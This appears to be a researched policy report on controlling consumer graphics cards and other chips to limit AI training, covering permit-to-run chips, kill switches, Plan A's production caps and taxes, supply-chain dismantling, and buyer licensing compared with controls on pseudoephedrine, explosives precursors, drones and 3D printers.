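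Leaving circuits out of a chip is harder to circumvent than detecting a workload, because software cannot add the 64-bit units that a GeForce chip lacks. But it requires designing a separate chip for games. Nvidia can currently sell one design as both a gaming card and a workstation card, which spreads its development cost.

### Is a "non-AI-capable" gaming chip possible?

Critics say the idea makes no sense, because graphics and AI both consist largely of multiplying and adding, and a chip that couldn't multiply or add would barely function as a computer. Recent games make graphics and AI even harder to separate, because they use AI to produce the picture.

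Nvidia subtitled its technical paper on the RTX 50 series "Built for Neural Rendering". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the cards when they came out as a fusion of AI-driven rendering and ray tracing (Nvidia, 2025). HotHardware's *NVIDIA RTX Blackwell In-Depth* describes a new processor on the chip that schedules AI and graphics work together across the different cores.

A neural network can generate most of the pixels in a game's picture. In a common setting for 4K screens, the card draws a picture with a quarter of the pixels and DLSS enlarges it. DLSS can also insert three generated frames for every frame the card draws. With both features in use, the card draws only one pixel in 16, and a neural network generates the other 15. Without matrix units, the player would have to accept a less sharp or less smooth picture.

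Still, games don't need everything that training needs. DLSS runs a network that Nvidia has already trained, and a trained network usually works well with low-precision numbers. Training normally needs totals kept in 32 bits, which Nvidia says even the first matrix units provided. A maker could therefore keep fast low-precision arithmetic for games and remove the more precise kind.

Leaving only the short-number matrix units would save DLSS but wouldn't slow training any more than removing all the matrix units, because the ordinary cores could still do 104.8 trillion operations a second. It might slow training less, because some developers already train large models partly with 8-bit numbers and could use the remaining units if they kept rounding errors under control.

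The critics are right that no gaming chip can be incapable of AI, but the idea of a chip that is bad at training large models is coherent. One supporter thinks the worst outcome for gamers would be AI graphics that are almost, rather than entirely, indistinguishable from video. That seems a fair description of the effect of a modest cut to the matrix units, but it understates the loss to people who render large scenes or run language models at home, because a memory limit would affect them every day.

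A redesign would also take years to have much effect because, like Nvidia's mining limiter, it would apply only to new cards. Existing RTX 4090s and 5090s would keep their full speed until they wore out or a government bought them back.

### Chips that need a permit

A permit-to-run chip works at full speed only while it has a valid permission from whoever controls the scheme. One version would work like this:

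1. The maker gives each chip a unique number and a key that can check the regulator's digital signature but can't forge it.
2. The owner obtains a signed message that allows this chip a certain number of operations.
3. The chip checks the signature and counts its operations as it works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new message.

Because the chip only counts, the regulator doesn't need to know what the owner is doing. Choosing the allowance is difficult. Suppose a gamer plays for four hours a day and uses the matrix units at 30 per cent of their top speed during play, which averages 5 per cent over the whole day. Someone training a model day and night at 40 per cent uses eight times as much. An allowance just large enough for the gamer would slow training on that card eightfold, but a person could make up for this by using eight cards. An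 animator or a scientist who runs a card overnight would need a larger allowance and would have to give a reason.

Most research on such controls concerns data-centre chips. The Center for a New American Security and RAND, two American think tanks, published proposals in January 2024. In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne and other researchers described flexHEG, a design that encloses an AI chip and a separate processor in a casing that protects them from tampering. The processor would check the chip's work against rules that several governments could agree on. An American lawmaker that year proposed requiring location checks on AI chips and restrictions on starting them up, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*.

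These ideas would be harder to apply to gaming cards. Inspectors can visit a data centre to look for broken seals, but people keep gaming cards in private at home for years. A tamper-proof casing would raise the price of a $549 card by a much larger percentage than that of a $31,000 chip. If the permit service shut down, perhaps because the company behind it went bankrupt, every card that relied on it would eventually stop working properly.

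### Privacy, ownership and kill switches

A leading technical adviser to the American government on chip export controls spent months looking for a way to block only the dangerous uses of AI chips while preserving everyone else's privacy. The adviser concluded that there probably isn't one, and sees no meaningful precedent in the history of computing. The adviser also rejects the comparison with uranium controls that supporters of chip controls often make. A government can track uranium without watching the people who use a reactor's electricity, but the owner of a chip uses it directly, for all kinds of work.

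This objection is strong against firmware that inspects what a card is doing. It is weaker against slower matrix units or a plain count of operations, which work without examining what the card is used for. But those limits can't exempt harmless uses, so a laboratory predicting protein shapes would be slowed as much as someone training a forbidden model. To exempt the laboratory, a regulator would have to find out what it does. The adviser accepts that some export controls and identity checks on customers are justified, and objects mainly to stricter control over the world's computing power.

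Supporters of open hardware object to locked devices even when nobody monitors the user. Vipra argues in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that temporary licences would let a chipmaker or a government decide how people may use products they have bought. Vipra also warns of "function creep", in which a control spreads beyond its original purpose, as when police adopt face recognition to find missing children and later use it for mass surveillance. A permit system designed to stop dangerous training could later be used to enforce copyright or to punish a company that had fallen out with the government.

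Some hobbyists would prefer a slower card without locks to a fast one that needed a permit. One wrote during a debate on Plan A that they would rather go back to the hardware of 10 to 20 years ago than have a modern chip with deliberately crippled functions.

Vipra's article is about AI chips, and much of it concerns American power over other countries. Vipra argues that if controls drove China to make its own chips, the surveillance would remain even though its original purpose had failed. Even under a treaty between the United States and China, each would have to convince the other that it wasn't secretly making chips without the controls.

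Nvidia publicly opposes any mechanism that would let someone else disable its chips. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a post in August 2025 rejecting kill switches and backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the company was under pressure from some American lawmakers, who wanted such access, and from Chinese officials, who alleged that it already existed.

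Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit in chips that also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the American government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. The post compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after the sale.

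Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, since customers abroad may avoid chips that the US government can turn off, but the security point is still a good one. An attacker could unlock every card by stealing the key that signs permits, or disable the cards by disrupting the service. Even an honest operator can make a mistake that affects many cards at once, as Nvidia did when it accidentally removed its own mining limiter.

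The post objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, or that a user can't turn off, but not to optional software. In December 2025 Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service that data-centre operators can install and that can show where their chips are. Congress has also moved away from compulsory switches, as the narrowed Chip Security Act shows.

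## Capping or taxing the output of consumer chips

A government could limit how many chips manufacturers sell, or tax the chips so that fewer people buy them, without restricting the design of graphics cards. Plan A keeps both measures in reserve in case the world's output of phones and computers grows too fast.

### What Plan A is

The AI Futures Project published Plan A on 9 July 2026 and was still correcting it in late September, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, runs the group. Plan A is a year-by-year story in which the United States makes good decisions, other countries pursue their own interests, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

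Under the central agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit. AI then improves under a limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause AI progress at about the level of the most gifted humans and use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

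Unlike the MIRI agreement, Plan A lets computing power grow quickly. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes a limit of fourfold annual growth in robots and AI chips, and an American cap in 2032 of 80 million robots and five billion H100-equivalents. Companies need permits to produce either, and in the story a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

Cheaper hardware puts a time limit on the agreement. Once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding a few, and neither country could trust the other. Scott Alexander writes in his introduction that stopping this trend completely might require "authoritarian-seeming interventions", so the preferred course is to finish before the problem becomes pressing.

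### What would happen to phones and home computers

Alexander also describes the consumer provisions in his article on chip regulation for Astral Codex Ten. He wrote a small part of Plan A but isn't a listed author, so his account is second-hand.

Under a cap or tax on the output of consumer chips, people would keep the devices they already own. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world today, linked together. Alexander can just about imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many, but not in secret. The danger would come later, if factories made so many more devices that someone could gather the same computing power unnoticed.

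If production seemed to be heading for about twice its current level, governments might therefore:

- cap production and let companies trade permits;
- redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI;
- do both, with a cap on ordinary chips and no limit on redesigned ones.

Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. He says the likely result is a brief tax that would keep demand at about its 2034 level until companies redesigned their chips. Buyers would pay more but wouldn't need a licence.

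### How much computing power people own

A rough count of the world's consumer devices provides a check on the estimate of 5 to 10 per cent. The table uses round figures for annual sales and guesses for the average speed of devices in use, many of which are several years old.

| Device | Sold each year | Years in use | Number in use | 16-bit operations a second, per device | Total H100-equivalents |
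|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards, including those in laptops | 60 million | 5 | 300 million | 50 trillion | 15 million |
| Other PCs | 200 million | 5 | 1 billion | 5 trillion | 5 million |
| Phones | 1.2 billion | 4 | 4.8 billion | 2 trillion | 10 million |
| Games consoles | 25 million | 6 | 150 million | 15 trillion | 2 million |
| All | | | 6.25 billion | | 32 million |

The total could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. On these figures, 5 to 10 per cent is 310 to 625 million devices, with a combined computing power of 1.6 to 3.2 million H100-equivalents.

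The largest training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To finish one in 100 days, the devices would have to do 5.8 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, less than 0.2 per cent of what all 6.25 billion could do at top speed. The Plan A estimate is therefore about right if linked devices reach 2 to 4 per cent of their top speed, compared with around 40 per cent for chips in a data centre.

Even 2 to 4 per cent may be too high. The fifty café PCs in the earlier example would reach less than 2 per cent with the usual training method, and most homes have slower connections than those PCs. Memory is also a problem, because training a model with a trillion weights takes about 16,000 GB. If each phone could spare 4 GB, one copy of the model would need 4,000 phones, which would have to exchange results during every calculation.

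Nobody has linked home devices on anything like this scale. During the Covid pandemic, Folding@home drew 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second from two million volunteers' devices, according to *GPT@home*, in which the company Gensyn argues for training AI in the same way. In theory, that equals about 2,400 H100s. The work was also easier to distribute than AI training, because the volunteers' machines could simulate proteins separately. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a language model with only 10 billion weights that many contributors trained together from different places.

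A government that wanted to cheat would also do better with hidden AI chips than with consumer devices. A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up from the AI Futures Project, cites the group's median estimate that a secret Chinese project could start with 1.5 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, before subtracting any that inspectors found. Those chips would have about as much computing power as 5 per cent of the world's consumer devices and would work together perhaps ten times as efficiently.

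Home devices are also becoming a smaller share of the total. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, projected that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027. That implies about 44 million at the end of 2026, already more than the 32 million in the table.

### When production would double

Doubling by the mid-2030s means growth of about 7 to 9 per cent a year. Alexander seems to be measuring computing power rather than the number of devices, and the figure looks low for computing power. Nvidia's best gaming card has become about 28 per cent faster each year. If all gaming cards improved at that rate and sales stayed level, their combined computing power would double in less than three years. The number of devices produced might never double, because sales of phones and PCs have barely grown for a decade. The measure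 would therefore have to be specified in any law.

By Alexander's own estimate, chip production would reach the trigger in the mid-2030s even without an AI-driven economic boom, while Plan A was still in force, though he suggests that the world could perhaps skip the consumer measures in that case. With a boom, production could reach the trigger much sooner. The review describes American output growing by more than 80 per cent a year from 2033, and chip production growing at that pace would double in 14 months.

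Setting the trigger at twice the present level is cautious, because a secret project would still need more than 300 million devices if their number doubled but their speed didn't, and more than 150 million if their speed doubled.

Better algorithms would make a bigger difference. If the computation needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, a model that takes 5 to 10 per cent of today's devices would take 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of them after three years, even if production didn't grow. Plan A also includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, but if those failed, a trigger based on production alone would come too late.

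### How a permit would affect the price

Alexander doesn't describe the permits for consumer chips in detail, but under a conventional cap-and-trade scheme, the government would generally set a total for the year and issue permits that add up to it. A chipmaker would have to hand in enough permits to cover each chip it sells, and could buy spare permits from other companies. A handful of firms, such as Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, design most consumer chips, so officials would deal with them rather than with PC buyers.

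Suppose people buy 50 million gaming cards a year at an average price of $500, the average card scores 2,000 TPP, and one permit covers 1,000 TPP.

1. The government wants to cut sales to 40 million average cards, so it issues 80 million permits.
2. Suppose that every $10 on the price puts off a million buyers. Demand falls to 40 million when the average card costs $600.
3. Two permits are then worth $100, or $50 each.
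4. All the permits together are worth $4 billion a year.

The price would rise to $600 whether the government auctioned the permits or gave them away, since 40 million people would pay that much. An auction would bring the $4 billion to the public. If manufacturers received the permits free, they could charge the same price and keep the money.

At $50 a permit, the cost would fall very unevenly on different products.

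| Product | Launch price or assumed price | TPP | Cost of permits | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 5070 | $549 | 1,976 | $99 | 18% |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | $1,999 | 6,704 | $335 | 17% |
| AMD Radeon RX 9070 XT | $599 | 3,114 | $156 | 26% |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | $699 | 2,400 | $120 | 17% |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | $3,999 | 2,000 | $100 | 3% |
| Ordinary phone | $400 | about 32 | $1.60 | 0.4% |

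Phone buyers would hardly notice the cost of permits, although phones make up most of the world's devices. Someone buying a DGX Spark to work on AI would pay a smaller percentage on top of the price than someone buying a games console. Manufacturers could cut the number of permits they need by slowing a card's matrix units, as Nvidia did for China, so permits based on TPP would encourage some redesign without requiring it.

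A tax of $50 per 1,000 TPP would give the same result if the government guessed demand correctly. Suppose a popular new game led 60 million people to want a card at $500. With the tax, the price would stay at $600 and sales would rise to 50 million, whereas the cap would hold sales at 40 million and the price would rise to $700. A cap suits a government that worries about total computing power, while a tax gives buyers a more predictable price.

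Neither a cap nor a tax would quickly reduce the number of cards people own. If higher prices led people to keep their cards for six and a quarter years instead of five, annual sales could fall from 50 million to 40 million and there would eventually still be 250 million cards in use.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue for permits with a different purpose, which is to reward efficiency. They argue that AI companies' reliance on ever more computing has shut out academics and smaller firms and increased environmental harm. Rewarding efficiency has a drawback for a cap meant to prevent dangerous AI, because more efficient training lets people do more with the chips they already have.

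### Evidence from the shortage of 2025–26

Gamers have already faced a chip shortage without any legal cap. From late 2025, memory makers shifted production towards the fast memory used in AI chips. Micron, one of the three largest, announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. Securonix's *The phone is shrinking part two* claims that 2026 would be the first year in thirty in which Nvidia released no new gaming card, because AI chips were taking up production capacity. Securonix is a security company, so its blog is weak evidence about the chip market.

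By November 2026 the American price of an RTX 5090 was $4,600 above its launch price, the increase that the worked example would produce if each permit cost $686 instead of $50. Some buyers will therefore pay several times the launch price when cards are scarce. But the effect of a 20 per cent cut in production can't be worked out from this increase, because the price also depends on how many cards Nvidia sold and how many buyers wanted them for AI. The worked example is also uncertain, because it depends on how buyers respond to higher prices. If each $10 increase put off only 250,000 buyers, the average card would have to cost $900 instead of $600.

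Plan A's economic forecasts suggest that permits would be expensive. It forecasts that from 2033 governments will pay every American $25,000 a year or more out of the wealth that AI creates. People with that much extra income would not give up a new computer to save $100. Consumer permits would also have to be separate from those for data-centre chips, because otherwise AI companies would outbid gamers and buy nearly all of them.

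A strict limit on AI chips could make gamers' graphics cards cheaper, because it would free memory and factory space. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* says governments could control AI chip production "with minimal impact on consumer hardware". That is plausible if a halt keeps ordinary chip factories open. Plan A would help gamers less, because it lets AI chip production keep growing.

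### Objections to a production cap

Readers of Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone could separate AI chips from other chips without the government micromanaging every design. One reader replied that regulators could restrict only chips optimised for AI and leave a wide safety margin. A cap on all consumer chips avoids the problem because it counts every chip, but the problem returns when redesigned chips become exempt. Somebody then has to decide which designs are bad enough at AI, and the "brief" tax could last until they do.

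A cap also treats all buyers alike. If each card needed $100 of permits, a secret project buying 100,000 cards would pay an extra $10 million, which a government could easily afford. The buyers priced out would be those with the least money, including students and small laboratories. Supporters of a cap can reply that it is meant to limit the total that anyone could gather, and that officials would look for secret projects in other ways.

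Dividing a cap between countries would be difficult. According to the review of Plan A, a per-person limit on robots would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many each country already had. The same dispute could arise over phones and graphics cards. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A assumes away such conflicts when it calls worldwide participation "surprisingly easy". A production cap is particularly vulnerable to countries that refuse to join, because manufacturers could build new factories there.

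### Dismantling the supply chain

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an April 2026 proposal by Krueger, who works on AI safety, would go much further and get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would buy out the companies and pay owners, perhaps well above the market price, to hand in chips that officials hadn't found. They might also have to monitor people who had worked in the industry to make sure that nobody started again in secret.

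The argument for acting early is that it avoids worse measures later. If dangerous AI gets cheaper every year, Krueger expects governments to drift towards mass surveillance, or to bomb data centres after a disaster. Removing the hardware while most of it is still in data centres would require neither. *We need a hardware moratorium now* also favours controlling factories, arguing that a chip factory is harder to hide than a data centre. Before the present AI boom, Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* proposed regulating chip factories to delay computer simulations of the human brain.

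Krueger thinks consumers would lose little besides AI if governments reversed a decade of progress in AI hardware, because phones and laptops haven't improved much recently. That may be true for someone who mainly reads email, but not for gamers. Nvidia's leading gaming card in mid-2016, the GeForce GTX 1080, did about 9 trillion 32-bit operations a second, a twelfth as many as the RTX 5090. Animators and scientists who use gaming cards would lose as much.

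The effect on everyone else depends on which facilities would close. A reader of Krueger's post asked whether TSMC would shut down entirely, since the proposal seems to assume that people would still get new phones and laptops. TSMC makes the main chips for many of those devices. Krueger's list of places that governments could close includes the quartz mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Manufacturers melt silicon for all kinds of chips in crucibles made with this pure quartz, so closing the mines would affect far more than AI.

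The AI Futures Project is interested in a version of Plan A that lies between these positions. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, criticised the plan for building up "dry tinder", a huge stock of AI chips that companies could quickly turn to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests that a version relying mainly on limits to computing power could address this criticism and would be easier to enforce. But with fewer AI chips, gaming cards would make up a larger share of the remaining computing power, and AI developers would have more reason to buy them. Governments might then need the consumer cap well before the mid-2030s.

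One defender of Plan A thought that dismantling the supply chain might work as well or better, but saw a danger that a secret project with 100,000 chips could take the lead if the rest of the world had destroyed its own. The same project would gain little advantage while everyone else had millions of chips.

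## Licensing buyers, and what other controlled goods show

Under a licensing system, officials would decide who may buy or own powerful chips, whereas a production cap treats all buyers alike. Neither of the main proposals would require gamers to hold a licence. Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, companies that buy AI chips would register with the government, accept inspections and need permission to resell. Under the MIRI agreement, governments would only monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. But an ownership ceiling depends on knowing who owns what, and if the ceiling fell as algorithms improved, licensing individual buyers would be the obvious next step.

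Governments already control some goods that most people use harmlessly and a few use to do damage, such as cold medicines, bomb-making chemicals, drones and 3D printers. Their experience gives some idea of what a licence for graphics cards could achieve.

### What a licence would contain

A licence for accelerators, meaning AI chips and powerful graphics cards, would need a threshold. If it were one H100-equivalent, someone could own two RTX 5090s without a licence but would need a licence for a third. A shop wouldn't know how many cards a customer already owned, so the government would have to record sales to people below the threshold as well, or trust owners to come forward when they crossed it. Recording sales could mean keeping records on millions of people, even if only a few thousand needed a licence.

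The seller would check the buyer's identity and licence and record the card's serial number. Micro Center's form for the RTX 5090 was a private version of this, and American rules on chip sales to China already require customer checks. Online marketplaces would have to make the same checks for used cards, or the system would cover only new ones.

The register would list each owner's name and address and each card's serial number and TPP. Keeping it accurate would be harder than setting it up. If a fifth of registered cards changed hands every year and a quarter of those sellers forgot to report it, 5 per cent of the entries would become wrong each year, and 23 per cent would be wrong after five years. Car registers avoid much of this problem because the old owner stays liable for fines until the transfer is on record, and because police can read a number plate. Police can't easily see a graphics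 card, because it sits inside a computer in someone's home.

Resale rules could follow those for cars and make the seller responsible until the buyer registers the card. Requiring official permission for each sale, as Plan A would for companies, seems excessive for a $300 used card. Inheritance needs its own rule, because a family may not know that a relative's computer contains a controlled card. The rule might give an executor 90 days to register the cards, sell them to a licensed buyer or hand them in, with no penalty for an honest mistake.

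Inspectors could check large holdings in person and rely on paperwork for the rest. Visiting everyone with three gaming cards would take far more staff than visiting the sites above 16 H100-equivalents, and would find much less. Penalties could range from a small fine for late registration to prison for hiding a cluster. People who already owned cards would need time to register them without punishment.

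### Cold medicines

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant and the main ingredient that American home laboratories use to make methamphetamine. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) describes how controls on its sale developed. In 2004 Oklahoma became the first state to make pharmacists keep the medicine behind the counter, ask for photo identification and log every sale. More than 30 other states had passed similar laws by November 2005. A federal law that followed in 2006 limits each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month. Buyers must sign a logbook and enter their name, address and the time of sale, which the seller checks.

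Police reported more than 24,000 methamphetamine laboratory incidents in 2004, a count that includes dump sites and abandoned equipment. The number fell to about 7,000 in 2007, and officials gave most of the credit to the sales limits. By 2010 it was back above 15,000. Officials blamed a simpler way of making small batches, and groups of people who each bought the legal maximum and pooled it. A box that cost $7 or less in a pharmacy could be resold for $30 to $100, so the limit made it profitable to buy on another person's behalf.

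Many states then linked the logbooks electronically, so that a shop could refuse a customer who had already reached the limit elsewhere. In 2011 the main system covered 11 states and blocked about 435,000 purchases while allowing 15.5 million. Yet in Kentucky, which began tracking in June 2008, incidents rose from 442 that year to 1,758 in 2011. The system could block a person who exceeded the limit, but not a group whose members each stayed within it. Buyers also evaded the limit with false identity documents. In one Tennessee case, at least eight people used more than 70 false identities over nine months, and the system blocked only one purchase.

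Officers in Indiana and Tennessee also told GAO that automatic blocking had made investigations harder. Their older systems let the sale go through and recorded the offence, which gave police a suspect and grounds for a search warrant. For a chip register, recording a suspicious sale may be more useful than refusing it, because the card will still exist a month later and police can seize it.

The tracking system shows that identity checks on this scale are feasible. In the first seven months of 2012, it handled 18.7 million purchases in 17 states, a rate of about 32 million a year. That is roughly half the number of graphics cards bought worldwide each year. The medicine's manufacturers paid for the system, and chipmakers could presumably afford one too.

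### What happened to the supply of methamphetamine

Closing home laboratories was worthwhile in itself, because they burn and poison people, including children. But the laws were also meant to make the drug scarcer, and those results are much less encouraging. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) compared changes in states that had just introduced controls with changes in states that hadn't yet. They could do this because 35 states passed their laws at different times between 2004 and 2006.

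The laws cut the number of laboratories by 36 per cent. Most of those that disappeared were small, so domestic production fell by less, about 25 per cent. The researchers found no rise in price after allowing for purity, and no change in drug-related arrests or in the share of workers and hospital patients who tested positive. They concluded that users had switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere, which fits official reports of rising imports from Mexico.

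A more recent study, from 2023, found instead that prices rose by 30 to 55 per cent, with the largest increases far from the Mexican border. It is included in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a 2025 systematic review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray. The 2023 study also estimated that the controls had at least doubled the cost of making the drug in the United States, but that imports had cancelled 62 to 83 per cent of the effect on prices. Whichever finding on prices is right, imports replaced most of the lost supply.

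Methamphetamine has remained plentiful. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's *2019 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2019) put average purity above 90 per cent and found that the price of a pure gram fell by 17.6 per cent between 2013 and 2017. Mexican cartels now make the drug in secret laboratories in Mexico, according to a Small Wars Journal summary of the agency's 2025 assessment. *DEA chief says meth surge 'frightens' him* (Barr and Levine, 2025) reported that the agency warned of a surge in methamphetamine use in July 2025.

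Some states went further and required a prescription. Studies in the review found that Mississippi's requirement cut laboratory seizures by 50 to 77 per cent but didn't change the price of the drug. Oregon's similar law had no measurable effect, perhaps because an earlier sales law had already left few laboratories to close. The Tan Sheet's *Research Refutes Rx-Only Pseudoephedrine Requirements* reports a claim by the medicine's manufacturers, who opposed such laws, through their trade group that a prescription rule would cost Oklahoma $59 million a year. The group had an obvious interest in the matter, and GAO found too little data to determine what patients in Oregon and Mississippi had lost.

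The review's comparison of retail and wholesale interventions is more useful for chips. Its 26 studies covered 37 interventions against illegal drugs, mostly controls on their ingredients. Seven of the 25 interventions aimed at retail sales worked, compared with five of the ten aimed at wholesale trade. The most lasting success was a 2006 American rule on a chemical used to make cocaine. Afterwards, the price of cocaine doubled and the number of people who had used it in the past year fell by 32 per cent. Use had barely recovered eight years later.

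Two interventions closed companies that were diverting chemicals to drug makers, and both worked. After the American closure in 1995, methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California fell by half, but they were close to their old level within 18 months because producers had found other suppliers. There are few cases, and Giommoni and colleagues didn't combine the results statistically because the measures differed so much. Still, the results suggest that controls work better where few companies handle the goods, as long as no one can replace those companies quickly.

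### Explosives precursors

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) controls chemicals that people can turn into homemade explosives. Some have ordinary uses at home, such as cleaning or fuelling model aircraft. The public may not buy or possess the most dangerous ones above set concentrations unless their country licenses them to. Before issuing a licence, officials consider why the applicant needs the chemical, whether something safer would do, how they will store it and whether they have a criminal record. A licence lasts at most three years.

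Shops and online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions, including attempted ones, to the authorities within 24 hours. A seller might become suspicious if a customer can't explain what the chemical is for or wants an unusual amount. Businesses that buy for professional use don't need a licence, but the seller has to check what trade they are in and keep a record for 18 months.

Most governments chose a ban over a licence. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists the measures in all 27 member states and Norway. Seventeen have a ban, eight license at least one substance, and the entries for Austria, Germany and Spain don't specify which they use. A ban costs less to run than a licensing office, and few voters want concentrated acids. Far more people use graphics cards, so a total ban on them would be much less popular. Still,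 a country told to license people who own several cards might find it simpler to ban owning more than two.

There is little evidence on results. The regulation replaced one from 2013, which an official evaluation found "only partially effective", according to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2018). Fewer of the chemicals were on the market and the authorities were detecting more potential threats. But countries had different systems, and awareness of the rules varied between businesses in the supply chain, which matters because a seller who doesn't know that a product is on the list won't report anything.

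Nobody has yet shown how much the 2019 version improved on this. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019) gives 2 February 2026 as the deadline for its evaluation, which the European Commission was still working on in November 2025. According to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a page on a Norwegian site that follows EU law, the Commission had announced in July 2024 that it would revise the rules to correct shortcomings the evaluation identified. Attacks with homemade explosives are also rare, so it would be hard to prove that a rule had prevented one, even with a good evaluation.

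For graphics cards, requiring shops to report suspicious sales is more promising than licensing buyers. A shop can easily notice an order for 40 RTX 5090s from a customer with no obvious business, and other customers would have no forms to fill in. Repeated small orders would be much harder to notice.

### Drones

Since December 2015 the United States has required owners to register drones that weigh more than 250 grams. Registration costs $5 and lasts three years. A hobbyist registers once and puts the same number on every drone, so the government has a list of hobbyists but not of their individual drones. Professional operators register each drone separately. Failing to register can bring a civil fine of up to $27,500, and in criminal cases a fine of up to $250,000 and three years in prison.

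Nearly 300,000 drone owners registered with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the first month, and the total passed 600,000 within a year. That is impressive for a new rule, but the totals don't show what share of owners complied, because the FAA can't count those who didn't register. Sales figures don't show how many owners had to register, because they include toys below the weight limit, drones that have crashed, and several drones belonging to one person.

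A federal appeals court also struck down the register for hobbyists in May 2017, ruling that the FAA had no power to impose it because Congress had forbidden new rules for model aircraft. Congress restored registration that December. A number printed on a drone was little use to someone watching it fly past, so the FAA later required registered drones to broadcast their identity and position. The equivalent for graphics cards would be the location checks that Congress has considered for exported AI chips.

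Manufacturers responded to the weight limit much as Nvidia did to the 4,800 threshold. In 2019 DJI, the largest drone maker, released a 249-gram model, with a 199-gram version for Japan, where the limit was then 200 grams. This was a good outcome because lighter drones do less damage when they hit someone. Splitting computing power among more and weaker cards reduces the danger much less, so licensing would have to be based on an owner's total computing power.

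Drone registration is probably the closest model for a register of graphics card owners. It is cheap and open to nearly everyone. But it depends on owners being honest, and someone assembling a secret cluster is the least likely to register.

### 3D printers

3D printers can make gun parts. In early 2026, lawmakers in New York, Washington state and California proposed requiring the machines to include software that detects these parts and blocks their printing. The bills put the duty on manufacturers and don't require buyers to hold a licence. They are too recent for anyone to have measured an effect on crime.

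Manufacturers and open-source developers object that a printer receives only thousands of instructions to move a nozzle and melt plastic, so the software would have to work out from them what object is being printed. Many gun parts look like brackets or tubes, so a filter strict enough to catch parts with slightly altered shapes would also stop people from making harmless things. Checking designs against an online database could expose a company's unreleased products. Small firms would have to pay for certification, and many printers run open-source firmware that their owners can rewrite.

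The last objection is weaker for graphics cards, since no hobbyist can build an advanced GPU at home and Nvidia already controls its cards' firmware. But AI training is harder to recognize than a gun part, because it has no fixed form, while a gun part has to fit the rest of the gun.

An earlier New York bill, from 2023, would have required a criminal background check for anyone buying a 3D printer capable of making a gun or its parts. The legislature didn't pass it. Nearly every 3D printer can make some part of a gun, so the check would have applied to schools and hobbyists too. A licence for any chip that someone could use for AI would be just as broad, which is a good reason to base the threshold on the size of a holding.

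### The comparison with controlled medicines

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, argues that Plan A's rules for AI chips resemble those for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that buy them register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors across the state can check. He writes that few people would call this a surveillance state, and that AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them.

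He distinguishes between a rule's direct effect, which can be to make a product more expensive or harder to get, and the wider damage that enforcing it can do. The American ban on cocaine led to unannounced police raids, street searches and foreign cartels. Rules for Xanax factories led to none of these, and a month's supply of the drug still costs $14. He expects Plan A to move AI chips from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation. These figures are guesses. His own was 40th to 75th, a chip expert's was 20th to 95th, and an AI model's was 60th to 97th.

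Alexander's essay defends light regulation, but he admits that the system is "extremely burdensome" in the aggravation it causes doctors and patients. They fill in more forms and argue with pharmacists, patients often miss prescriptions because something went wrong, and there are occasional "crippling shortages". The burden he describes falls mostly on people who need the product and have done nothing wrong.

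The choice of Xanax also makes the comparison look milder. Xanax is in a less restricted class of medicines, and a doctor can authorise up to five refills. Adderall prescriptions can't be refilled, and the government sets a yearly quota on how much of the drug's active ingredients companies may make. An Adderall shortage that began in 2022 left many patients without their medicine. The quotas can't fully explain it, because manufacturers sold only about 70 per cent of what they were allowed to that year. Even so, Adderall is the better guide to AI chips, which also combine tight controls with fast-growing demand.

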